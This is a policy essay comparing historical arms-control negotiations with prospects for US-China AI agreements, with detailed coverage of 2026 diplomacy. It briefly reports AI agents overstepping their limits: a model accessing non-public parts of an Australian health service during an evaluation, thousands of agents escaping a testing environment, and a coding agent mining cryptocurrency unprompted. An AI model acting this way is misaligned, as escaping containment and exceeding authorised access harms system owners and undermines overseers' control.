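The gap was also about to widen. The new American ships would have weighed 618,000 tons when finished, and the Japanese ones 289,000. If both countries had completed them, Japan's share would have fallen, unless it could also afford the eight more ships it had planned.

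Kato Tomosaburo, Japan's navy minister and chief delegate, overruled his own officers and accepted the 60% ratio. He wanted good relations with the United States and worried about the cost of a naval race. He also saw that a treaty would shrink the American fleet and make it less of a threat, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains. In return, he got a ban on new fortifications on many of the three powers' Pacific islands, which made it harder for the American navy to fight near Japan.

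Advocates of a lead can fairly cite this case. The United States could outbuild Japan, both governments knew it, and Japan accepted a ratio that its navy considered too low. But in return, Hughes agreed not to finish some American ships. He offered to limit the gap when most of it had yet to open, and Japan could check that the shipyards had broken up the hulls. He may also have been giving up a lead he could not have kept. According to a U.S. Navy history, American voters had just rejected President Wilson's agenda, including his plan for more than 50 additional first-line ships.

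Japan stayed in the treaty for 14 years. Naval officers who resented the ratio began to challenge it in 1930, when a conference in London discussed limits on smaller warships. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and left at the end of 1936. Situational Awareness mentions the treaty as an example of disarmament that made a fast-changing situation less stable. That assessment seems too harsh, because the treaty stopped the race in battleships for over a decade.

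### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. On 14 June its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to a United Nations commission that an international authority should control atomic energy. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment that no member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, each only after the matching stage of international control was working, as the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes.

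Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's office for scientific information, he wanted countries to ban the possession, production and use of atomic weapons first and discuss enforcement afterwards. He also refused to give up the veto. Neither side changed its position in the next six months. The commission endorsed the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept them from taking effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

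The Baruch Plan of 1946 asked the Soviet Union, the weaker side, to open its territory and stop its weapons programme while the United States still had bombs. Even after the Americans had dismantled the last one, they would have known how to build more. This commitment problem might be enough to explain the Soviet refusal. Stalin also had an alternative, because his scientists were already working on a bomb and needed only three more years.

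The Soviet Union might have rejected a fairer offer too. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. So we can't tell from this case whether the plan failed because of the order of its concessions. But the American monopoly on the atomic bomb was not enough to get the Soviet Union to sign.

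Aschenbrenner could reply that the American lead in 1946 wasn't decisive, because the United States had only a handful of bombs and the Soviet army was in the middle of Europe. That is reasonable, but it means the coalition would need a bigger advantage over China than the United States had over the Soviet Union as the only country with the bomb.

### The test ban and the wait for parity

By 1963 the Soviet Union had plenty of nuclear weapons, but the United States had several times as many. That August the two countries and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had also discussed banning underground tests, but could not agree on how many inspections that would require.

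The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did not reduce the American lead in nuclear weapons. Both sides could keep improving their warheads through underground tests, and each could detect forbidden tests from outside the other's territory. The Soviet Union broadly complied, although underground tests in both countries sometimes leaked radioactive material. Evidently, rivals can reach an agreement despite a wide gap in power if the agreement hardly affects that gap. This is encouraging for Anthropic's hope of cooperation on particular issues, such as testing AI models for dangerous abilities.

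The Soviet Union responded differently to American proposals that would have preserved the gap. In 1964 the United States suggested that both sides freeze their strategic forces. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, writes that the Soviet Union refused because it was behind. President Johnson tried again in 1967 and met the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, where Kosygin changed the subject whenever Johnson raised strategic arms. The Americans then had 1,054 launchers for long-range land-based missiles and expected the Soviet Union to have no more than about 550 by mid-1968. Soviet leaders wanted to reach parity before negotiating.

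Cooper (2025), in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?*, notes that the two governments later switched positions on a freeze. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union had the larger nuclear arsenal and the United States was building up. Moscow now supported a mutual freeze, and the Reagan administration opposed it because it would lock in a Soviet advantage. The comparison is imperfect because the leaders, the weapons and much else had changed. But the countries and the basic proposal were the same, and each side refused a freeze when it was behind and expected to catch up.

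Serious talks began in November 1969, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up with the United States. In May 1972 they produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and a five-year agreement on offensive missiles known as SALT I. Each side was ahead by one measure. According to Kieninger, SALT I allowed the Soviet Union 2,347 land- and submarine-based missile launchers and the United States 1,710. But many American missiles could carry several warheads, and a White House official calculated totals of about 5,900 warheads for American missiles and 3,700 for Soviet ones.

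The ABM Treaty limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. Cooper thinks American programmes helped to bring this about. The Soviet Union rejected limits on missile defences in 1967 but agreed to them after Washington pressed ahead with its own defences and with missiles carrying multiple warheads. Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, doubts that the American programmes had this effect. The American system, Safeguard, was so unpopular that it survived a Senate vote in 1969 only because the vice-president broke the tie. She suggests that Soviet leaders may have wanted limits anyway because they worried about the cost and whether the technology would work.

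The negotiating record partly supports Woolf. When the Americans suggested in April 1970 that each side defend only its capital, the Soviet delegation quickly agreed. Later that year, Moscow proposed a separate treaty on missile defences. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, rejected the proposal because he wanted to keep the issue as leverage over Soviet offensive missiles. The leverage had some value, since he did get limits on those missiles, but by then the Soviet Union no longer needed persuading to limit defences.

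The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. In 1989, the Soviet government admitted that a radar it had built near Krasnoyarsk violated the treaty.

### The lead in multiple warheads

SALT I did not cover multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), the weapon in which the United States had its clearest lead. MIRVs let one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. The United States began flight-testing them in August 1968, five years before the Soviet Union did.

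Gerard Smith, the chief American arms negotiator, wanted to trade this lead away. In 1969 he proposed that both countries stop where they were, with no multiple warheads and no missile defences. His agency predicted that the Soviet Union could fit eight warheads on each of its heaviest missiles by 1978. With 400 of those missiles, it would have 3,200 warheads, enough to threaten the American missiles in their silos.

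The timing also affected verification. American satellites and radar could probably detect flight tests, so a ban on testing looked enforceable. Once either side had finished its tests and deployed the missiles, the other could not tell how many warheads a missile carried without inspecting it.

Nixon did not allow Smith to make the offer. Congress wanted a ban, so the White House proposed one in April 1970, but Kieninger concludes that it designed the proposal for the Soviet Union to reject. The proposal required on-site inspections and prohibited testing and deployment, but it allowed production, which the United States still needed. The Americans had almost completed their tests, so a test ban would mainly have stopped the Soviets. The Soviet Union, which still needed to test, replied with a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and included no inspections.

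The blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) quotes the memoirs of Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington. He thought the Americans made little effort to discuss multiple warheads because theirs were ready and the Soviet Union had not begun testing its own.

The Soviet Union started testing multiple-warhead missiles in 1973 and deploying them in 1974. The United States now wanted limits, and in May 1973 Kissinger proposed that the Soviets stop testing multiple warheads on land-based missiles while the United States kept the multiple-warhead missiles it already had. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, rejected this outright. Kissinger privately called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward". He proposed unequal limits again the next year, but Brezhnev insisted on equal ones. In November 1974 President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 multiple-warhead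 missiles for each side.

The lead had therefore not won the Americans better terms than parity. It had also encouraged the spread of multiple-warhead missiles, which hurt the Americans because Soviet missiles could lift heavier loads. The Department of Defense's own history says that a couple of hundred Soviet missiles, once accurate and fitted with multiple warheads, could have destroyed the American land-based force in a surprise attack. The Atomic Archive's *Easing The Tensions* says the two countries' combined arsenals grew by 12,000 warheads over the following decade.

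Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences of multiple warheads more carefully. Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) finds this disingenuous, since everyone involved in the decision knew what would follow. It also reports that Melvin Laird, Nixon's defence secretary, defended multiple warheads as the only affordable answer to the Soviet build-up, because Congress was hostile to military spending. William Hyland, who worked closely with Kissinger, thought the refusal of a ban had damaged American security, but he doubted that Nixon could have made the Pentagon accept a ban and tight limits on missile defences, and then persuaded Moscow to agree.

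Hyland may be right about Moscow, but nobody knows because Smith never got to ask. Of all these cases, this one most resembles the AI proposal. The Americans had a lead of a few years in a fast-changing technology, and a limit would have been easiest to check before the other side caught up. They thought the lead was too valuable to give away, and became interested in a deal only when it was running out. The allies could easily do the same with AI.

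### Missiles in Europe and the argument over the 1980s

Supporters of negotiating from strength most often cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, but the United States started out behind the Soviet Union in these missiles. In 1976 the Soviet Union began to deploy the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit Western Europe from Soviet territory. NATO had no comparable missile in Europe. In December 1979 NATO announced that it would deploy almost 600 American missiles from 1983, and offered to negotiate limits on both sides in the meantime.

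President Reagan proposed in November 1981 that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union should have any intermediate-range land-based missiles. The Soviet Union rejected this, and walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived in Western Europe in November 1983. In January 1985 it agreed to return. In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty that eliminated all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed about 1,750 missiles and the United States 846, and each let the other's inspectors verify this. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile.

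Cooper credits the deployments. Several American officials who worked on the negotiations told him that Moscow became serious once it saw it could not stop NATO from deploying. He also notes that the Soviet Union agreed to return to the talks two months before Gorbachev took power, so his arrival can't explain that decision.

Woolf stresses that the first effect of the deployments was to end the talks. When Einhorn examined American leverage in *Negotiating from strength* (1985), many of the new missiles were in place and there was still no treaty. Woolf finds the same pattern in the negotiations on long-range weapons that led to the START treaty of 1991. American military spending rose by 34% between 1981 and 1986, from $317 billion to $426 billion, and the talks made no progress while it was rising. They took nine years and slowed towards the end because the two sides had to agree on how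 to count the new American weapons.

She thinks Gorbachev mattered at least as much. Between October 1986 and June 1987, he went from offering to withdraw the missiles from Europe to offering to ban them worldwide, which was close to what Reagan had asked for in 1981. Gorbachev's predecessors had faced the same American missiles and had offered nothing comparable.

Another explanation is that the Soviet economy could no longer support the competition. Cooper reports that a Soviet negotiator privately admitted to his American counterpart that economic worries added to the pressure from the American programmes, and he suggests that the burden may have helped Gorbachev's rise. But he also cites the historian Beth Fischer, who questions the popular belief that the arms race caused the Soviet economy to collapse. The economy had been doing badly for years under leaders who made no such concessions,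 so its decline alone doesn't explain the timing.

Soviet documents have weakened one part of the case for the build-up, the claim often made by Reagan's admirers that his Strategic Defense Initiative forced Moscow to give in. Reagan launched the programme in 1983 to develop defences against nuclear missiles. The analyst Pavel Podvig concluded in 2017, from official Soviet papers, that it mostly complicated the negotiations, because Soviet experts soon identified ways to counter it without matching it. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev offered deep nuclear cuts only if the programme was limited, and Reagan refused to limit it. The INF Treaty became possible after Gorbachev dropped that condition the following February.

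The deployments probably gave the Americans something to trade, and Gorbachev was willing to trade. NATO governments had recognised in 1979 that Moscow was unlikely to give up the SS-20 unless it faced a similar threat. Without Gorbachev, the outcome might have been a rough balance of missiles in Europe, or no treaty.

Cooper describes the successful strategy of the 1980s as arms racing from behind, to convince a rival that it could not keep its advantage. He warns that a country seeking nuclear superiority would have almost no chance of reaching an agreement. Even if he is right, his account does not support building a large lead. Applied to AI, his argument gives China a reason to build up before it negotiates, but gives the United States a reason only to avoid falling behind.

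The United States did once get a deal from a position of clear superiority. In January 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and left Russia nearly bankrupt, the two countries signed START II following less than a year of talks. Russia agreed to give up all its land-based missiles with multiple warheads, including the heavy SS-18s that the United States had been trying to eliminate for 20 years. The United States agreed to scrap its own MX missiles, which the Pentagon had largely lost interest in.

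START II never entered into force. As Woolf tells it, Russian officials worried from the start about whether they could afford to maintain their forces under its terms. NATO's expansion and its 1999 war over Kosovo then kept reminding them how weak they had become. Russia abandoned the treaty in 2002, when the United States left the ABM Treaty, and kept the SS-18 missiles that START II would have eliminated. The stronger side got Russia to sign, but kept acting in ways that gave Russia reasons to regret it.

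### Whom the Non-Proliferation Treaty bound

Aschenbrenner cites the regime built around the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent for leading first and sharing afterwards. He calls this "the only path that's been shown to work".

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their weapons, and promised only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. Nearly every country has joined. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

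That is a good record, and better than many people expected in the 1960s. But the Soviet Union was one of the countries that kept their weapons. It helped the United States write the treaty because it, too, did not want West Germany or anyone else to have the bomb. The treaty put no limit on the Soviet arsenal, which roughly quadrupled between 1968 and 1986. So the bargain that Aschenbrenner admires was not designed to stop an equal rival and never did. The United States had offered the Soviet Union something closer to his plan in 1946, and the Soviets turned it down.

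Another approach also worked. The ABM and INF treaties limited what the superpowers themselves could do, and each side gave up something comparable.

Aschenbrenner might answer that if superintelligence gave the coalition a decisive lead, China would not be an equal rival. It would be more like Canada or Sweden in 1968, which had the skills to build a bomb and decided against it. But some of the countries that decided this had American protection, and many had no superpower as an enemy, whereas China would be accepting permanent inferiority to the country it most fears. It would also have to accept this while already competing and only months behind. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had never started a nuclear weapons programme.

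In a closer AI equivalent of the treaty, the United States and China would agree on rules and then press everyone else to accept them. That could be valuable, since neither government wants terrorists or small hostile states to have superintelligence. But the coalition would have to accept China as a fellow leader, which Aschenbrenner's plan is meant to avoid.

### How much the cases can prove

The record contains fewer than ten cases, and most involve the same two countries. The gaps in power also did not arise at random. The superpowers reached parity at about the time the Vietnam War had made Americans tired of paying for the Cold War, and that fatigue would have encouraged arms control whatever the balance of missiles.

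The offers also changed with the gap. Governments that were ahead tended to propose freezes or staged plans that would have preserved their advantage, so the other side may have refused more because of those terms than because it was behind. A leader that offered equal limits while still well ahead might be more likely to get an agreement, but these cases provide little evidence either way. Hughes came closest in 1921 by giving up the most tonnage, and Japan signed, although he still demanded a permanent advantage over Japan.

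Nuclear weapons differ from AI in a way that could support either argument. Once each superpower could destroy the other, extra missiles added little, which made parity easier to accept. A lead in superintelligence might never stop being useful. In that case, the coalition would have more leverage than the Americans ever had, but also find it harder to stop at any agreed limit.

With those cautions, the table compares the cases.

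| Case | Size of the gap | Was it growing? | What the stronger side gave up | Did the weaker side sign and comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Moderate: Japan had about 70% of American strength | Likely to grow if both finished the ships they were building | 30 ships, half of them unfinished, and new Pacific fortifications | Yes, until Japan left in 1936 |
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | American monopoly | No, the Soviet Union was three years from a bomb | Its bombs, but only after controls were in place | Refused |
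| Limited Test Ban, 1963 | Large American lead | About to shrink | Tests above ground, as did the other side | Yes, apart from leaks |
| Freeze proposals, 1964 and 1967 | Large American lead | Shrinking | Further growth, while keeping its lead | Refused |
| SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972 | Near parity | Soviet Union gaining in launchers, United States in warheads | Nationwide missile defences, on both sides | Yes, with one admitted Soviet breach of the ABM Treaty |
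| Multiple warheads, 1969–74 | American lead of about five years | Growing until the Soviet Union began tests in 1973 | Nothing until the lead was ending | Refused unequal limits, then matched the weapon |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Soviet lead until NATO deployed its own missiles | Closing from 1983 | About 1,750 Soviet missiles, for 846 American ones | Yes, until the dispute that ended the treaty in 2019 |
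| START II, 1993 | Large American advantage in money and power | Growing | MX missiles it no longer much wanted | Signed, then abandoned it in 2002 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Nuclear powers against countries with no bomb | Growing | Civilian technology and a promise to negotiate disarmament | Mostly yes, but it did not limit the Soviet arsenal |

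## How China has negotiated from behind, on nuclear weapons and on AI

Most of those treaties were between Washington and Moscow, so China's own diplomacy is a better guide to how Beijing might respond to a coalition ahead of it in AI. China has been behind the United States throughout their arguments over nuclear weapons and AI, and it has refused some terms and accepted others.

### Nuclear weapons

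When the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on the Limited Test Ban Treaty in July 1963, the Chinese government called it a "big fraud" and accused the three of protecting their nuclear monopoly. China was then less than 15 months from its first nuclear test. The treaty still allowed underground tests, but these would have been much harder for a country that had never tested a bomb than for experienced ones. It would therefore have restricted China's weapons program more than the programs of the countries that wrote it.

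Chinese leaders had some reason to be suspicious. President Kennedy hoped the treaty would help keep the bomb from China. He told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about ways to stop the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev was not interested. Beijing proposed instead a world conference to ban and destroy all nuclear weapons, which was easy to offer because China had none.

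China also denounced the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory and stayed outside it until March 1992, although the treaty would have let China keep its weapons, as it let the Soviet Union. By 1992 staying out had become awkward, since France was about to join and China would have been the only recognised nuclear power left outside. By then China also had a force that it considered sufficient. It was clearly not waiting for parity, since it had a couple of hundred warheads and the United States had more than 10,000.

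Four years later, in September 1996, China accepted a limit on itself by signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. It had carried out 45 tests, compared with at least 1,000 by the United States. China had finished a last series of tests during the negotiations, which made stopping easier. Still, a government that accepted limits only at parity would have kept testing. The treaty's terms were the same for every country, but the US Senate rejected it in 1999 and China has never ratified it.

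In 2020 the Trump administration tried to bring China into its arms talks with Russia. China had roughly 300 warheads, while the United States and Russia had around 6,000 each. Fu Cong, who ran arms control at the Chinese foreign ministry, replied that China would join the next day if the Americans cut their arsenal to China's level, and added that he knew they wouldn't. The Soviet Union had avoided talks in 1967 for much the same reason. China also had more to fear from inspectors than the United States or Russia did, because an enemy that knew where 300 warheads were might hope to destroy them all. China has roughly doubled its arsenal since 2020.

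China refused limits while it was building the nuclear force it thought it needed, and became more flexible once it had enough. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to stop China short of superintelligence, because China may not consider any lower level of AI enough.

### Joining the World Trade Organization

China accepted much harder terms in trade negotiations. It joined the World Trade Organization (WTO), which oversees the rules for most world trade, in December 2001 after 15 years of negotiation. It agreed to cut its average tariff on industrial goods to about 9% and to open banking, insurance and telecommunications to foreign companies. It also accepted conditions that most members had never faced. For 12 years, other countries could restrict surges of imports from China more easily than surges from elsewhere. For 15 years, they could treat China as a non-market economy when judging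 whether its exporters were selling too cheaply.

China's deal to join the World Trade Organization is the best case in its record for advocates of a lead, because the United States was far stronger economically and China still signed. But China got a great deal in return. It needed the American market, and until then Congress had fought every year over whether to keep normal tariffs on Chinese goods. The deal ended that uncertainty, and Chinese exports rose about sevenfold in the ten years after China joined. Premier Zhu Rongji also wanted foreign competition to help him push through reforms of state-owned companies.

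Washington nearly missed its chance. Zhu came to the United States in April 1999 with far-reaching concessions, and President Clinton turned him down. A month later American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called a mistake, and Beijing suspended the talks until the autumn. The two sides settled in November on terms close to those Zhu had offered in April.

Joining the WTO differed from the nuclear cases mainly because it made China stronger. China lost trade each year it stayed out, whereas a test ban or a cap on warheads would have kept it weaker than its rivals. Membership also gave China some protection if the stronger side broke the rules, because it could bring cases before WTO panels. It won several against the United States.

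An AI coalition could not easily copy this bargain. China would probably most want advanced chips and access to the best models, and the coalition would be withholding both to stay ahead. American officials have also come to regret the WTO terms. In 2018 the US Trade Representative told Congress that the United States had been wrong to support China's entry on terms that had failed to open the Chinese economy.

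### The talks of 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to ChinaTechNews, the talks failed partly because the Americans wanted to concentrate on technical matters and the Chinese wanted a broader discussion. Seth Center, who led the American team, thought China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy" did not suit such a new and fast-changing subject. The Americans also had trouble working out whom to negotiate with, because several Chinese agencies oversee AI.

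China has raised the issue of chips from the start. Its delegation protested against American restrictions at the Geneva meeting, and Beijing has often asked Washington to ease its export controls as a condition for talking about AI.

In November 2024 President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, declared that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither gave up much, because neither government was known to want a machine to make that decision, and the United States had already adopted the rule for itself. The declaration did not provide for inspections or penalties. It did not lead to more talks, and the two governments held no official discussions on AI in 2025. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, they agreed only to work together on AI.

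### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to restart the AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent, speaking on the sidelines, promised a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". He said the two sides could have "wholesome discussions" about AI "because we are in the lead". He doubted they would be having the same discussions if China were that far ahead.

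The promised protocol was a plan to talk and did not limit what either country could build. The summit also set up a Board of Trade, but CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that it was aimed at "non-sensitive goods", which appeared to exclude AI, advanced chips and export controls. Scholars at the centre for AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai were more hopeful, and thought the meeting had helped bring AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for talks between the two countries (Fudan CGAIG, 2026).

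Some influential Chinese experts already wanted to go further. *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition* reports that Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, warned an audience at the US Capitol in April that if any one country was unsafe, every country was. He and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, called for worldwide efforts to regulate AI development and even slow it. Chinese diplomats had also floated the idea of a pause.

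Over the summer China put more effort into its own institutions. In July it and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. According to Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, some people in Washington saw this as a response to Pax Silica, the American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. A country that is behind can find more allies in a large forum than in two-party talks, and China has preferred large forums since at least 1963, when it proposed a world conference.

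### Amodei's slowdown and China's answer

The quarrel over distillation had been growing since Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused Washington of double standards and "AI hegemonism", as Tsinghua CISS recounts. On 8 September the FBI and the National Security Agency formally accused the labs and said the Chinese government probably knew what they were doing. The ministry threatened to retaliate if Washington punished the labs. Two days later Anthropic alleged that people in China's armed forces and defence companies had entered weapons plans and surveillance data into its Claude model.

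Amodei called for a global slowdown on 12 September. He also wanted to stop sales of chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on distillation, chip smuggling and Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. Chinese state media denounced the proposed slowdown as a ploy to delay China's AI. Chen quotes a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, who warned that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only harm efforts to govern AI. Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan, told the same newspaper that governance should not become a way to lock in existing technological advantages.

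Xin's complaint is very close to what the Chinese government said about the test ban in 1963, and Amodei's terms gave the complaint some basis. Democracies were to keep their lead, so China would have been agreeing to stay behind if it slowed down with them. The American freeze proposal of 1964 had the same defect, but it did not come with a demand to cut off the other side's supplies.

China might still have rejected an equal slowdown. Its diplomats may have been sincere when they talked of a pause, but a pause is easier to propose when the other side is ahead and has more to give up. Ma Jihua, a Chinese technology analyst whom Chen also quotes, said China's progress "will not be constrained by the US".

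China's distrust of American motives also went beyond the chip dispute. In an essay published the day after Amodei's call, Chen Yixin, China's intelligence chief, accused "hostile forces" of using AI to spread political rumours and warned that some countries could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons. According to ChinaTechNews, he promised deeper international cooperation on AI, especially with developing countries, but did not mention talks with the United States.

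### The dialogue and the incident channel

American officials wanted a round of talks devoted to AI before Xi visited Washington in late September. Their priority was a joint working group of technical experts with the authority to negotiate. After many delays, AI became one item in trade negotiations between Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan, told ChinaTechNews that he was "not that optimistic" about getting more than a statement of principles from the summit.

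The summit did slightly better than that. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' nearly identical announcements. They set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The Chinese text calls it the AI Dialogue, although Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that according to the White House both sides had agreed to use Trump's term.

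An incident channel could prevent a crisis by allowing a quick explanation. In June 2026 an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during what the company described as an internal training and evaluation exercise. If an American model did the same to a Chinese government system, Beijing might take it for an attack.

But the announcement left out nearly all the details the channel needed to work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that by mid-November no public document specified who would staff it, what counted as a reportable incident or what either government had to do after an alert. Neither government had promised to report any specific kind of incident, so one that kept quiet about an accident would not clearly have broken the agreement.

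Some people on the Chinese side seem to have wanted more. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, spoke to someone involved in the negotiations and set out possible aims for the next session in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two countries would agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents each must report, how quickly, and what happens if one fails to report. More countries would also have a say. These aims are not an official position, but if Beijing adopted them, the reporting rules would be more binding than anything the two governments had agreed on AI so far.

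Bessent's list for November only partly overlapped with this one. In a speech on 10 November, he repeated the plan for incident alerts and said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes his warning that "we should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

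### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he describes the understanding in one place as covering "any military decisions" that AI makes and in another as covering only "major" military operations. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version of the rule but perhaps not the second.

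The Chinese account contains neither version. In *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, the report by China's state news agency, Yang and Wang (2026) write that Xi said the two countries should work together to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. They do not mention military decisions. The leaders may well have discussed them, but it is hard to hold a government to a promise it has not published. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

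Trump went further than his treasury secretary. *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him telling reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together. Yet on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) had reported that he opposed worldwide rules. The two positions are compatible if he wants only the United States and China to write the rules. Neither government has published any such rules.

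It is also unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) had announced a "next round" that month, since China counted the September trade negotiations as the first. When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry on 8 October when the meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend, the spokeswoman referred the reporter to the department in charge, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*. Neither government had given a separate date by 17 November, and a week later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the session as due that month.

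Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the leaders' meeting as the November exchange. If officials held a separate session, neither side seems to have publicised it. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Did the American lead bring China to the table?

In May, Bessent said he doubted that the United States and China would be having the same discussions if China led. He may have meant that China was talking because it was behind, which advocates of a lead need to be true, or that Washington felt able to talk because it was ahead. If he meant the second, he may be right, but his remark would be little evidence of whether China becomes more willing to accept terms as the gap widens.

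If he was describing China, Beijing should become keener to talk after an American advance and less keen as its own labs catch up. The spring of 2026 fits this fairly well. Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April, the model's reported hacking ability alarmed several governments, and in May China agreed to restart talks that had been dormant since 2024. The autumn fits less well, because China agreed to more in September than it had in May, even though Kimi K3 had by then shocked Silicon Valley by how close it came to the best American models.

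ChinaTechNews reports nearly the opposite pattern. It says China has long resisted bilateral negotiations in areas where it thinks it is behind, and worries that talk of AI safety is a pretext for preserving America's lead. An adviser to the Chinese government told it that Beijing may no longer feel the need to link AI talks to chip supplies, because Chinese labs had released several impressive models since April. If this account is right, China is likely to become more willing to negotiate as its models improve, and to stop asking for chips in return, but to pull back if the United States moves clearly ahead.

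Events since 2024 fit this account somewhat better. When Chinese models trailed by more months, the two governments managed one round of talks and one declaration about nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel, and neither announced any easing of chip controls in return. In November the American rule on rented chips took effect the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety. Beijing sometimes suspends talks to punish Washington, as it did with nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan. It did not do so in November, which is some evidence that the link between AI talks and chips has weakened.

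Beijing may have had other reasons to stop asking for American chips. Washington had already loosened one chip control in January, which China may have seen as a concession. Chinese companies were also buying few of the H200 chips they were now allowed to have. Bessent said there was a "paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own chips, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". Beijing may therefore no longer want to depend on American chips, however good its models are.

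His comment also raises a problem for the idea that China talks when it feels less far behind. China is much further behind in compute than in models, so the idea explains its willingness to talk in the autumn only if Chinese leaders judge their position mostly by their models. If they judged it by chips, they should have been reluctant to talk.

The record is too short to decide between the two accounts. The United States led throughout, so we can't compare how China behaved when it was ahead. Trump and Xi also met three times between May and November while trying to steady relations over trade, and they may have reached agreements on AI partly because they needed something to announce. Most importantly, nothing they agreed to would have stopped either country from building a more powerful model. China's willingness to exchange views is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a limit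 on its most advanced AI, and its nuclear record suggests that it would resist one while it was still catching up.

Fear of AI may explain what happened in the autumn better than either side's position in the race. In September OpenAI revealed that thousands of its agents had escaped their testing environment, and a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control". Alibaba had already disclosed in 2025 that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without being told to, and in March 2026 the Chinese government had banned state employees from using a popular AI agent after warnings about leaked data. Xue Lan had recently told state media that models should not be allowed to keep improving themselves without human involvement.

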